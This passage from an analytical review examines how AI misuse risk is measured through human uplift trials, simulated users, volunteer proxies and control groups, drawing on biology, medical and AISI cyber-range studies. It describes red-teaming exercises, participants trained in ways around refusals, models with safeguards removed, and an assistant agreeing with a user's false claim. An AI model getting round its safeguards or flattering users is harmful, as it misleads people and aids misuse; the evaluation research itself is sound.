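When the models talked to participants, they named a relevant condition about 69% of the time, down from 95% without participants, probably in large part because participants had not told them enough. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message containing only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later.

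The second loss was larger. Even if every correct final answer came from the conversation, only about half of the participants who saw a relevant condition named one in their final answer. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants listed 1.33, of which 39% were correct. Participants therefore picked out the right suggestions only slightly better than chance.

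The models also caused some of the problems. Two participants described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In some conversations the participant steered the model away from a mistake, as OpenAI had in mind, but this was far from enough to close the gap.

People who used models were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were significantly worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The models did not help people in this experiment, although a test of the models alone would have suggested that they could help patients a great deal.

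Other automated tests would have misled developers too. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. They also replaced the participants with simulated patients, which named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations. How hard a scenario was for the simulated patients had no relationship to how hard it was for real people.

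Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit or the gap would grow. Participants received £2.25 and were not ill. Someone with a real headache or plan to hurt people might work harder at the conversation than they did.

### What remains of OpenAI's argument

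Both trials are evidence against the idea that a person will usually get more from a model than a script does. Expertise may make little difference. Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which AI alone did better than doctors using it. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In the other, doctors with a language model only slightly outperformed doctors without one.

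OpenAI could reply that exam questions and short medical scenarios leave little for a person to add. Its own participants worked on open-ended research tasks, where much of the skill is in deciding what to ask. The objection is fair, but neither trial tests it well. The closest evidence comes from the long virology task, but the refusals and the differences in marking make the comparison between people and models hard to interpret. The averages are also a poor guide to the most skilled users, who may get more out of a model than any simple script does.

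OpenAI's conclusion that tests need people survives better than its reason for it. Suppose that a tester knows the standalone score $S$ and the control group's score $C$, but has not measured $A$, the score of people who have the model. The tester might use $S - C$ to estimate the uplift, which is really $A - C$. The two are related by

$$S - C = (A - C) + (S - A)$$

so the estimate is wrong by $S - A$, the gap between the model alone and people using it. If this gap were always about the same size, the tester could subtract it and do without the trial.

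But the gap varies widely. It was 24 percentage points on the molecular biology test, 18 on LAB-Bench and roughly zero on the pathogen test. On Humanity's Last Exam it was minus 7, although that figure depends on very few answers. For naming medical conditions it was more than 60 points. The models also did far better alone on the medical scenarios than on the biology benchmarks, yet the biology novices were the ones who benefited from having them.

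Several things could explain the difference. The biology novices had hours to work on each question and could compare newer models. They also started from about 5%, so they had a lot of room to improve, whereas many people already know something about common illnesses. A standalone score contains none of this information. In most of these comparisons, it would have been a rough upper limit on average human performance, but a developer could not have used it to predict whether people would gain a lot, a little or nothing.

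### When the model can act without a person

In both trials, a person had to understand the model's answer and act on it. Some models can now carry out computer tasks themselves, and for those tasks the standalone score measures more of the risk.

The clearest examples come from cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved 73% of AISI's expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. No model could complete any tasks at that level before April 2025.

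Those exercises test skills separately, so AISI also built simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, where a model has to combine those skills. One range has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed this range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10.

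In these tests the model's output is itself the simulated attack, so no user can leave out a symptom, mistrust a correct answer or choose the wrong suggestion from a list. A trial with novices supervising the model might even produce a lower score, because they could interrupt or misdirect it, whereas a sensible attacker would leave it alone.

The test still left some of the work of an attack to people. The networks were small and undefended, and the test began after the attacker had got in. Computing's article *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that the model had been "explicitly directed and given network access". A real attacker would still have to choose a target, break in and cope with defenders, and the standalone score doesn't show how well a novice with the model would do any of that. The 20-hour estimate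 is also a crude substitute for a control group, because it gives the time a person would need, not the share of would-be attackers who could finish.

Turning a model's answers into a biological threat still takes physical work, done either by a person or by laboratory equipment that the model can control. When a person does that work, the model's score on biology questions, tested alone, covers less of the risk than AISI's scores do for attacks on computer networks.

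## Whether a language model can play the malicious user

OpenAI compared human participants only with fixed benchmarks, but software can now converse with the model under test. If a simulated user asked the same questions and made the same mistakes as a person, developers could estimate how much help people get from a model without recruiting participants.

### How testers build a simulated user

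A simulated user needs a role, a goal, a rule for when to stop, and a way to score the result. τ-bench, a widely used test of AI customer-service agents, has all four. The role is a customer of an airline or an online shop. The goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, comes in written instructions, which also require the simulator to reveal information gradually and not invent any. Once the goal is met, the simulator ends the conversation with a stop marker. Software then checks whether the agent left the database of bookings or orders in exactly the right state and gave the customer the necessary information.

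The simulated user in *ChatBench* receives an exam question and writes a first message to the model. After each reply, it either writes another message or ends the conversation by committing to an answer. The score therefore depends on the simulated user's answer, not the model's, just as a human uplift study would score the participant's answer. This matters because people can fail to carry information from the model's replies into their final answers, as many participants did in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues.

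Simulated users are fast and cheap, and they spare people from working with dangerous material. According to *PersonaTeaming* (2026), interest in automated red-teaming grew because expert testing is hard to scale up and exposes testers to harmful content. In biological tests, a volunteer might also learn something dangerous. Using a simulated user removes most of that risk, though somebody may still have to read transcripts to check the scoring.

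Testers can also give a simulator the same instructions every time, whereas people who repeat a test remember their first attempt. The simulator's conversations still vary, because models choose their words partly at random. Developers also eventually withdraw old models. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models in the original τ-bench paper, but it was no longer available after October 2025.

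### Simulated customers compared with people

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people took over the customer's role in τ-bench. They attempted the same 165 tasks, with the same AI agent, as 31 simulators. The simulators were more cooperative than people, gave more information at once and were less likely to push back when something went wrong. The figures for GPT-4o show how large the differences could be:

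| Share of the customer's messages that were | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A real customer might begin with a first name and a request to return something, while a simulator often gives a full name, email address, order number and date in one message, so the agent has less to find out. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

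The researchers combined six measures of resemblance into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Some of the measures are crude, since software identified politeness and uncertainty by matching words. The participants were also playing a role, so they may have behaved differently from customers with a real flight to change.

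Telling a simulator how people behave did not solve the problem. When the researchers rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to reflect their findings, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The automatic scoring was unreliable too. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations the software scored as failures were successes, and that 33% of those it scored as successes were failures or only partial successes. A misuse test with scoring this poor could give the wrong result even if its simulator were realistic.

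Seshadri and colleagues tested the same agent with different models playing the customer. The agent's success rate on 115 shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore make an agent look almost nine percentage points better by changing the simulated customer.

They then had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks. In five runs with a simulated customer, the agent had completed three of these tasks zero times, three once, three twice, and so on up to five times, so its average with the simulator was 50%. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%.

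These averages are close, but the results differ greatly on some tasks. On the tasks that the agent never completed with the simulator, it succeeded in 30.8% of its conversations with people. On those it completed in three of five runs with the simulator, it succeeded in only 39.0%. Chance probably explains part of this, because five runs are too few to show that an agent can never do a task.

The simulator also represented some people better than others. Seshadri and colleagues found that the gap between simulated and real success rates, averaged over the six levels of difficulty, was 11.7 percentage points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among adults under 35, the gap was 18.9 points for both participants in India and speakers of African American Vernacular English. So a good match with one population is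 weak evidence of a good match with another, and developers know little about the population of malicious users.

### Training a simulator on real conversations

*ChatBench* tried to make a simulator more realistic by training it on what people had typed. It collected 7,336 conversations in which people used GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B to answer 396 questions about mathematics, physics and moral judgement. In only 34% of the conversations, the person more or less copied the question, got an answer and submitted it. In the rest, people often asked a related but different question, sometimes leaving out a number the model needed.

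The researchers used the conversations about 237 of the questions to train GPT-4o to play the user, and tested it on the other 159. They then calculated the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy across the test questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the simulator perfectly predicted which questions were harder for people using the model, and 0 would mean that it gave no indication.

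| What predicts people's accuracy | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated user was a worse guide to how well people would do than the model's standalone score. It rarely made the mistakes people make, so it greatly overestimated their performance. Training helped a lot, but for Llama the trained simulator was only slightly better than giving the model the question directly.

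A correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 accounts for about 40% of the variation between questions. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because some questions had as few as five human answers. The test questions also came from the same subjects as the training questions, so the result does not show that the simulator would work in a new subject. To train a simulator for misuse tests, developers would probably have to record many people attempting misuse tasks, which is the kind of human study they hoped to avoid.

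### Predicting a group and playing one of its members

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, asked a simpler question: can a model predict how a group of people will divide between the possible answers to a question? They combined 20 sets of data from surveys and experiments, covering matters such as moral dilemmas and economic choices. Their score compares a model's error with the error from assuming that people split evenly between the options:

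$$\text{score} = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{error of the model's prediction}}{\text{error of an even split}}\right)$$

A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than an even split scores 0. If 80% of people choose the first of two options, an even split is off by 30 percentage points. A model that predicts 62% is off by 18 points, which is 40% less, so it scores 40. The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.80, and ten models scored below zero.

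These models are now old, and current ones might score higher, since larger models generally did better. But a model that predicts a group's answers well may still be bad at playing one of its members. For example, it may correctly predict that 30% of pupils will get a question wrong, yet get it right every time it plays a pupil.

In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged about 8 to 11 on a reading test. The pupils got 69% of the questions right on average. The models were told to answer as a typical fifth-grader who might make mistakes, but every one scored above 95%, and the more capable models tended to be less realistic. The spread of the pupils' scores was closer to that of random guessing than to that of any model. Limiting how much of the text a model could use when answering made the simulated pupils more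 realistic, but such a limit would not reproduce a false belief that a person brings to the conversation.

### From harmless tasks to malicious users

No published study appears to have given simulated users and people the same misuse tasks and compared the results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared people with models working alone, and the simulated patients of Bean and colleagues had ordinary medical complaints. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested defences against both human and automated attacks. It explains that even attack success rates are hard to compare, because human attackers range from experts to beginners and software often makes orders of magnitude more attempts.

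Applying results from harmless tasks to malicious users therefore requires inference. Three differences seem especially important: malicious users may hide their aims, persist after a refusal, and misunderstand the subject.

**Hidden aims.** A simulator that reveals too much might also reveal the malicious purpose behind its questions. The model being tested would then refuse more often than it would with a skilled liar, and the test would understate the risk. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that models have difficulty with such roles. Models played 800 fictional characters, and other models rated how well each performance fitted the character. The average rating fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. Models did worst with manipulative and deceitful traits, and often replaced subtle malice with open aggression.

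A language model might convincingly play a malicious user who hides their aim well, since such a user may sound like any other customer and models are good at writing polite requests. But a model that bases the role on fictional villains would be an odd substitute for a real offender. The larger obstacle may be that the model has its own safeguards and refuses to play the part. A developer could use a version that doesn't refuse, but would then have to show that it behaves like a person.

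**Persistence.** *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. A simulator received the start of a real conversation and wrote the customer's next message. Among customers who did not buy, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Instructions that allowed simulated customers to lose interest reduced the average error, but mostly by making the simulations of customers who did buy too reluctant.

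This fault might matter less in a misuse test, because a simulator that never gives up could reasonably stand in for a determined offender. But it would overstate the success rate of people who ask on impulse and stop at the first refusal.

A novice who misunderstands the subject may ask the wrong question, reject a correct answer or miss a dangerous gap in a plan. A simulator with more knowledge of the subject will make these mistakes less often. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) describes a conversation in which a real user claimed that, for an outside observer, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The user then repeated the claim, but a simulator prompted to continue as that user generated a reply arguing against it.

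Huang's main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, disputed about half of the assistant's replies that took a wrong position and about a fifth of those that took a right one. Real users responded more to whether the assistant had agreed with them than to whether it was right. Language models did all the labelling, including judging who was right, so the exact figures are uncertain. If the pattern holds in misuse tests, simulated novices would correct errors that real novices would accept, and the tests would overstate what novices can get from the model.

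*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) cautions against using simulated users in adversarial tests, because these users often behaved in idealised ways or applied security rules too strictly.

These errors differ in direction and vary between models and settings, so a developer could not assume that a simulator gives a worst case or apply a standard correction. The customer-service simulators pushed back less than people did, but most of the newer ones that Huang tested in general conversations pushed back more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back after 50% of the replies that challenged the user's position, compared with about 21% for real users.

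Realism matters much less when red-teaming only aims to show that a model can release something. *PersonaTeaming* (2025), an earlier paper on the same red-teaming method, used invented personas to find a wider variety of attacks, not to reproduce how such people would really attack.

### What a simulator would have to match

To measure uplift, a simulator would have to match people both with and without the model. Let $A$ and $C$ again be people's scores with and without the model, and let $A'$ and $C'$ be the simulator's scores in the same two conditions. The simulated uplift, $A' - C'$, differs from the real uplift by

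$$(A' - A) - (C' - C)$$

A simulator that already knows the subject has less to gain from help than people do. Its errors would cancel out only if it did better than people by the same amount with and without the model. Suppose people improve from 10% to 30% with the model, while the simulator improves from 80% to 85%. The measured uplift would be 5 points instead of 20. If the developer kept a human control group and simulated only the people with the model, the measured uplift would be 75 points.

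The simulator would have to reproduce the spread of human results, including the few best, as well as the average, because a serious misuse attempt might come from an unusually skilled or patient person. It would also have to give up, misread answers and choose between suggestions roughly as often as people do.

Developers also want to know how the results change when they release a new model or strengthen its safeguards, so a simulator must react to those changes as people would. A simulator that looks realistic on average may not do so. When Huang showed Luna examples of real users' replies, Luna's overall rate of pushback moved closer to theirs, but it still pushed back about as often when the assistant agreed with it as when the assistant disagreed.

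Testers would need to check the simulator against people and tasks not used to build it, and repeat the check whenever they changed the model behind it. The Sim2Real paper suggests having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and includes easy and hard ones. For misuse, checking the uplift estimate would itself require a human uplift study, so a simulator could reduce the number of human trials but not replace the first one.

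## How well volunteers represent malicious users

Developers need human trials to check their simulated users, but misuse trials also use substitutes for malicious users. No responsible tester would recruit somebody who wanted to cause a pandemic, so these studies rely on law-abiding volunteers, called proxy participants. OpenAI's case for human testing assumes that these volunteers represent malicious users well enough.

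Volunteers don't have to resemble malicious users in every way. An uplift study estimates the difference between average scores with and without the model. If volunteers try less hard than real attackers would, and this lowers both averages by the same amount, the estimate is still right. Using volunteers biases the estimate only if they differ from attackers in a way that changes how much the model helps. Patience is a plausible example, because a patient person may eventually find online what an impatient one would get only from a model. A study of impatient volunteers could therefore overstate the uplift for patient attackers.

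Testers could correct for an unrepresentative sample if they knew how much the model helped each type of person and how common each type was among malicious users:

$$\text{uplift among malicious users} = \sum_g w_g u_g$$

Here $u_g$ is the uplift for people of type $g$, and $w_g$ is the share of malicious users of that type. Suppose a model adds 2 points for novices and 10 for trained biologists. The uplift among malicious users would be 3.6 points if one in five were biologists and the rest novices, and 8.4 points if four in five were biologists.

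A large study can estimate $u_g$, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends recording as much about each participant as ethics rules allow. The shares are much harder to estimate. Mouton and colleagues report that the Global Terrorism Database lists 209,706 attacks over 50 years, only 36 of which used a biological weapon. Computer crime should provide more cases, but testers would still need to know which offenders used AI and how. The RAND uplift study *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI developers and security teams build a widely accessible database linking misuse of AI to malicious activity online.

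### Three early role-play exercises

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) describes an exercise in a class at MIT. Students and instructors without scientific training formed three groups of three or four, and each group had an hour to find out whether chatbots would help them plan a pandemic. Each group shared one computer for the chatbots, and members could search the web on their own devices. The paper's evidence was what each group reported at the end. All three groups obtained relevant information. The paper concluded that as soon as scientists credibly identified agents capable of causing a pandemic, language models would make those agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

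*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* criticises the exercise for having no internet-only group. Soice and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They call their work a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment with detailed records, and say they published it because the results seemed concerning enough to address. That is a reasonable defence of publishing, but it doesn't justify so broad a conclusion. The students were also unusual novices because they had already heard experts discuss biological risks.

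*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon with 17 participants, from people with no biology background to biology graduate students. Each spent one to three hours trying to learn how to obtain a dangerous virus from two versions of Llama-2-70B, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anybody can download. One version still had its safeguards, but other developers had removed them from the second.

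The organisers told participants to play a terrorist who always admits his intentions. Few real attackers would do this, but the organisers wanted to imitate a future model with reliable safeguards, and the safeguards of 2023 were reliable only against openly malicious requests. Eleven of the 17 participants kept closely to the role. The safeguarded version almost always refused them, while the version without safeguards nearly always tried to answer. Nobody assembled a complete plan, though one participant came very close.

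OpenAI's objection that earlier red-teaming made no comparison with the internet applies to both exercises. The hackathon mainly compared a model with safeguards to one without them, which did not require an internet-only group. But Gopal and colleagues also concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, and that conclusion depends on what people could do without a model. According to their paper, online sources and scientific publications contain enough information for a suitably skilled person to work out several routes.

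RAND's exercise, which Mouton and colleagues published in January 2024, included an internet-only group. The main comparison involved 12 cells of three people. Each cell received one of four scenarios and played a hostile group, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. For each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and a model that RAND calls LLM A, and one had the internet and a second model, LLM B. RAND assigned the cells at random.

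Four experts in biology and four in security scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the two kinds of score into one measure of viability:

$$\text{viability} = \sqrt{\text{biological feasibility} \times \text{operational feasibility}}$$

A plan that scores 9 on one part and 1 on the other gets 3 instead of the ordinary average of 5, because an attack needs both parts to work. Plans made with a model averaged 3.30 and those made without one averaged 3.52, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). The experts rated none of the plans satisfactory.

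Walsh criticised RAND for not naming the models, since policymakers then can't tell which features of a model affect the result. RAND explained that it wanted to study language models in general and did not want individual examples to create misconceptions about one product. This is not very convincing, because the two models behaved differently. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web, while LLM B was more willing to answer but gave information that users had to check.

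### Motive and persistence

People who play a malicious role may not commit to it. One of RAND's four internet-only cells used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of its scenario, and received the lowest viability score of the four, 2.99. If the cell did badly because its members didn't believe in the task, their disbelief lowered the control group's average and made the models look more helpful than they were. Mouton and colleagues also say that members had different levels of commitment and different deadlines, and that some cells pursued lesser aims depending on how attainable they thought their objective was.

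Money can make volunteers work harder. Walsh notes that OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests using payment to imitate the motivation a malicious person might have. A bonus for good answers would do this better than an hourly wage, which people earn whether or not they succeed. But payment doesn't reproduce the fear of arrest. Somebody planning an attack might avoid a chatbot whose owner records conversations, while a volunteer has no reason to.

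More motivation should usually make people more persistent, but its effect on uplift is hard to predict. When LLM A refused to help, most of its users turned to a search engine. A more determined person might have kept trying the model and learned more from it, or might have wasted several days. They might also have found more on the web. Testers would have to vary the incentives in both groups to find out which effect was larger.

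In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a paper arguing for more uplift studies, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) say that findings from benign uses of AI do not readily carry over to malicious ones. Research on benign uses typically measures the average improvement for ordinary users, whereas safety research is concerned with the most a determined attacker could gain. A volunteer sample that matched the average attacker could therefore still miss the attacker who would gain the most.

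RAND has published a more worrying view since its 2024 exercise. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) conclude from a set of examples that models can already guide "motivated users" to develop biological weapons. Newer models may explain much of the difference from the earlier result. But the users also differ, because the 2024 participants were researchers whose commitment to their roles varied.

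### Time

Participants in the classroom exercise, the hackathon and OpenAI's study had between one and five hours. RAND's limit of seven weeks is closer to the time a group might spend planning an attack.

Extra time may lower the uplift by letting people without a model catch up by reading, or raise it by letting people with a model learn how to use it. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task. If web search works well but slowly, for example, a test with a short time limit would overstate the uplift.

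*STREAM (ChemBio)*, which includes advice from people who have run uplift studies, warns that AI may affect skill learning very differently over weeks or months than over days, and that developers may not have time for a long study before they release a model.

### Expertise and skill with AI

RAND's newsletter summary, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), describes the participants as teams of experts, but the full report makes a more modest claim. RAND suggested that each of the 12 cells have a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone with language model experience. Not all members were specialists in bioterrorism, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers accurately, which could have hidden an effect of the models.

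To learn more about the importance of experience, RAND added three cells to one scenario. Two had experience planning operations but little experience with biology or AI. The third was very experienced with AI but not with biology or operations.

| Viability score in that scenario | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cell | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Little biology or AI experience | no such cell | 2.12 | 1.25 |
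| Very experienced with AI | no such cell | no such cell | 5.24 |

The AI specialists got the highest score of all 15 cells. They had started late, and the judges did not formally discuss their plan, a step that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would still have left them well ahead of the other cells in their scenario.

The records suggest that skill with AI does not make a model much more dangerous. Mouton and colleagues report that the specialists earned their biology score mainly by reading scientific papers carefully, and that they did not rely on the model for the central parts of their operational plan. Walsh concludes that the choice of team probably matters more than access to a model. That is true of the scores, but the exercise can't show how experience affects uplift, because all three extra cells had a model and nobody knows how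 they would have done without one.

The hackathon provides some evidence that skill matters. Whenever a participant failed to find a key piece of information, Gopal and colleagues tested the version without safeguards and found that it could supply the information if asked the right question. Participants also lost a lot of time to false statements and invented references that an expert would have ignored. More skilled people could therefore have got more out of the model, although they would also have needed it less.

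Recruitment can also lead a study to overestimate malicious users' skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* predicts that most laboratory uplift studies will use college students, who are likely to be motivated and to know something about AI already. They may be better at using a model than many malicious people. But malicious people can learn, and a group could recruit a member with the right skills.

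### Working alone or in a group

OpenAI tested individuals because lone attackers have carried out biological attacks and can be hard to identify. It also recognised that groups had carried out some attacks, and said it planned to study group work.

A model could help a lone attacker more than a group, because it can provide expertise the attacker lacks. A group that already has a biologist may gain little from the model's advice on biology. But group members can check the model's answers and share what they learn about using it. None of the studies by Soice, Gopal, RAND or OpenAI assigned some people to work alone and others to work together on the same tasks, so they can't show whether a model helps lone attackers more than groups.

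### Protecting the public changes who takes part

Because the study could teach dangerous information to someone who would misuse it, OpenAI admitted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check. Gryphon Scientific trained participants on confidentiality and on dual-use research, which can serve both good and harmful purposes. Participants also signed nondisclosure agreements and gave informed consent through Gryphon's ethics review board. A supervisor watched the experts' screens.

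These precautions are sensible, but they select people unlike the malicious users they are meant to represent. Someone with a criminal record cannot take part, and someone who distrusts companies or dislikes supervision may not apply. Participants also know that they are being tested and that somebody will read their work. If this made them less willing to push a model past a refusal, the study would understate the uplift from a model with safeguards. No study described here has measured whether vetted and unvetted people gain different amounts. Measuring this directly would require giving the sensitive tasks to unvetted people. Testers could safely compare the two groups on harmless tasks, but the result might not apply to sensitive ones.

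Supervision also restricts how participants work. OpenAI attributes its five-hour limit to security. RAND let its cells work for weeks on a protected network, but barred them from using the dark web, printed material and sources in other languages, all of which a real attacker could use. The bans applied to cells with and without a model, but may have hurt the internet-only cells more, because a model can contain some of the same information.

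Similar choices may recur across studies because the same people helped run them. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* notes that Gryphon Scientific was involved in the studies by RAND and OpenAI and in a test by Anthropic. Two of RAND's eight judges were affiliated with the company. Agreement between these studies is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent teams.

### Information hazards and small samples

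An information hazard is harm that could come from spreading true information. OpenAI gave this as a reason to limit its study to 100 people. It wanted to repeat the study with later models, and each repetition would expose a new group to information about biological threats. If five developers each tested four models a year on 100 new people, 2,000 people would see such material every year. Vetting makes each of them less likely to misuse it but can't rule misuse out.

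Limiting the number of participants can make a study miss real effects. OpenAI also reduced the hazard by using a different agent and process for each task, so that a participant could learn only one stage of each of the five processes.

This protects the public better than a confidentiality agreement, because people can't reveal a complete process that they never learned. But it also means that participants don't have to make the stages fit together, as an attacker would, when a mistake in one stage may only become apparent in the next. If models are especially good at spotting conflicts between stages, OpenAI's tasks would understate the uplift. RAND's cells did face this difficulty because they planned whole attacks, but they produced 15 complete plans that RAND then had to keep secure.

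OpenAI found that detailed information was easy to find online. This weakens the hazard argument a little, because participants with only internet access may have learned little that a curious person couldn't find at home. The argument is stronger for participants who use a model that doesn't refuse requests, and strongest when they also work through a whole process.

Outsiders can't judge whether a task was realistic if it is kept secret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of public reports, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that such institutes also review study plans in confidence before data collection. Either arrangement would let an outsider check the choice of participants as well as the tasks.

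### What a practised user could do and what a typical user does now

OpenAI's training for participants covered common ways around refusals, and its experts had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse. RAND gave its cells a two-page introduction to AI assistants but left the models' safeguards in place. OpenAI's expert trial therefore came closer to measuring what a practised user could do with an unrestricted model, and RAND's exercise to measuring what a moderately prepared user could do with a public one.

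Developers have good reasons to test practised users. A malicious person can spend months learning to use a model, and safeguards that work at release may fail later. The hackathon showed how much changes when those safeguards are gone. A developer that tests only untrained people on the public version might approve a model because of protections it later loses.

When a developer's staff teach volunteers to use a chatbot and give them a version without refusals, the results are less useful for judging the present danger, because most people have neither advantage. If the developer reports a large uplift from such a study, readers may wrongly assume that the public version gives anyone the same help.

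How unrealistic a study becomes when refusals are removed depends on how well the model's safeguards work. In RAND's exercise, refusals severely limited what LLM A contributed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which used models from 2025, found that safeguards did not meaningfully impede the novices. Removing refusals from models like those would distort a study less than removing them from LLM A would have.

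Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that testers decide in advance which of these conditions might increase harmful uplift, such as training, extra tools or repeated practice with the model, and vary them in the experiment where possible. For example, a developer could randomly assign people to the internet alone, to the public model without training, or to an unrestricted model with training. Comparing the first two groups would estimate the current uplift for a typical volunteer, and comparing the first and third would estimate the uplift for a practised volunteer if the safeguards failed. To separate the effect of training from the effect of removing refusals, the developer would need at least one more group, and would therefore have to expose more people to the material or put fewer people in each group.

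## Control groups, sample sizes and the cost of repeating a trial

A developer who is short of participants risks a wrong conclusion by giving everyone the model and asking experts to estimate how they would have done without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-week trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which 77 novices worked in a laboratory with language models and the internet, and 76 with the internet only. When planning the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the control group would complete the main sequence of tasks, but only 6.6% did. Without a control group, they would have compared the model group's 5.2% with the expected 18.8% and concluded that the models made people much worse at the tasks.

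They made the opposite mistake about growing cells, a basic skill they expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. More than half of the control group managed it.

### What "without the model" means

Paskov and colleagues found that control groups vary a lot. Some studies allow only basic internet search, while others offer human experts or alternative software. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes a control condition of "2023 level online resources", meant to exclude the influence of AI. This is hard to recreate because even if a tester blocks the AI summaries in a search engine, many of the pages it finds may now contain AI-written text.

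The choice of control group also determines which question the trial answers. Let $W$ be people's success rate with a web free of AI, $P$ their rate with models that are already public, and $N$ their rate with the new model. Then

$$N - W = (N - P) + (P - W)$$

Suppose 20% of participants succeed without AI, 45% with the tools already available, and 50% with the new model. The new model's success rate is 30 percentage points higher than with no AI, but only 5 points higher than with existing tools. The 5-point difference is more relevant to whether releasing this model would make things worse, and the 30-point difference to how much danger AI has created overall.

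A developer that always compares its new model with the latest public one could miss a large change. If five releases in a row each add 5 points, no single trial will show more than 5, although the total is 25. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. A trial with three groups would avoid it but would need more participants.

The groups should differ only in their access to the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of 33 recommendations, suggests giving the control group the same interface with the AI features switched off, so that any benefit from a better layout isn't counted as uplift. Training can cause a similar problem, because a course on using AI may also teach some biology. Hong and colleagues gave all 153 participants the same four-hour course before assigning them to groups.

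### Covert use of AI

In a drug trial, people in the control group usually can't get the drug. In an uplift study, they may have a chatbot on their phones. If a share $c$ of the control group secretly uses the model and benefits as much as the model group does, then

$$\text{measured uplift} = (1 - c) \times \text{true uplift}$$

If 30% of the control group cheats by using the model, a true uplift of 20 points will look like 14. The trial would also need about twice as many participants to detect it, because the required number grows with $1/(1-c)^2$, where $c$ is the share of the control group that cheats. In a misuse test this error is dangerous because it makes the model look safer than it is.

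Hong and colleagues tried to keep AI help from reaching the control group. They gave participants laptops and phones to work on and blocked known AI tools for the control group on both the devices and the network. The two groups worked in separate spaces. Control participants could read forums but not post, and could not use email or messaging apps. Nobody was allowed to study the tasks at home.

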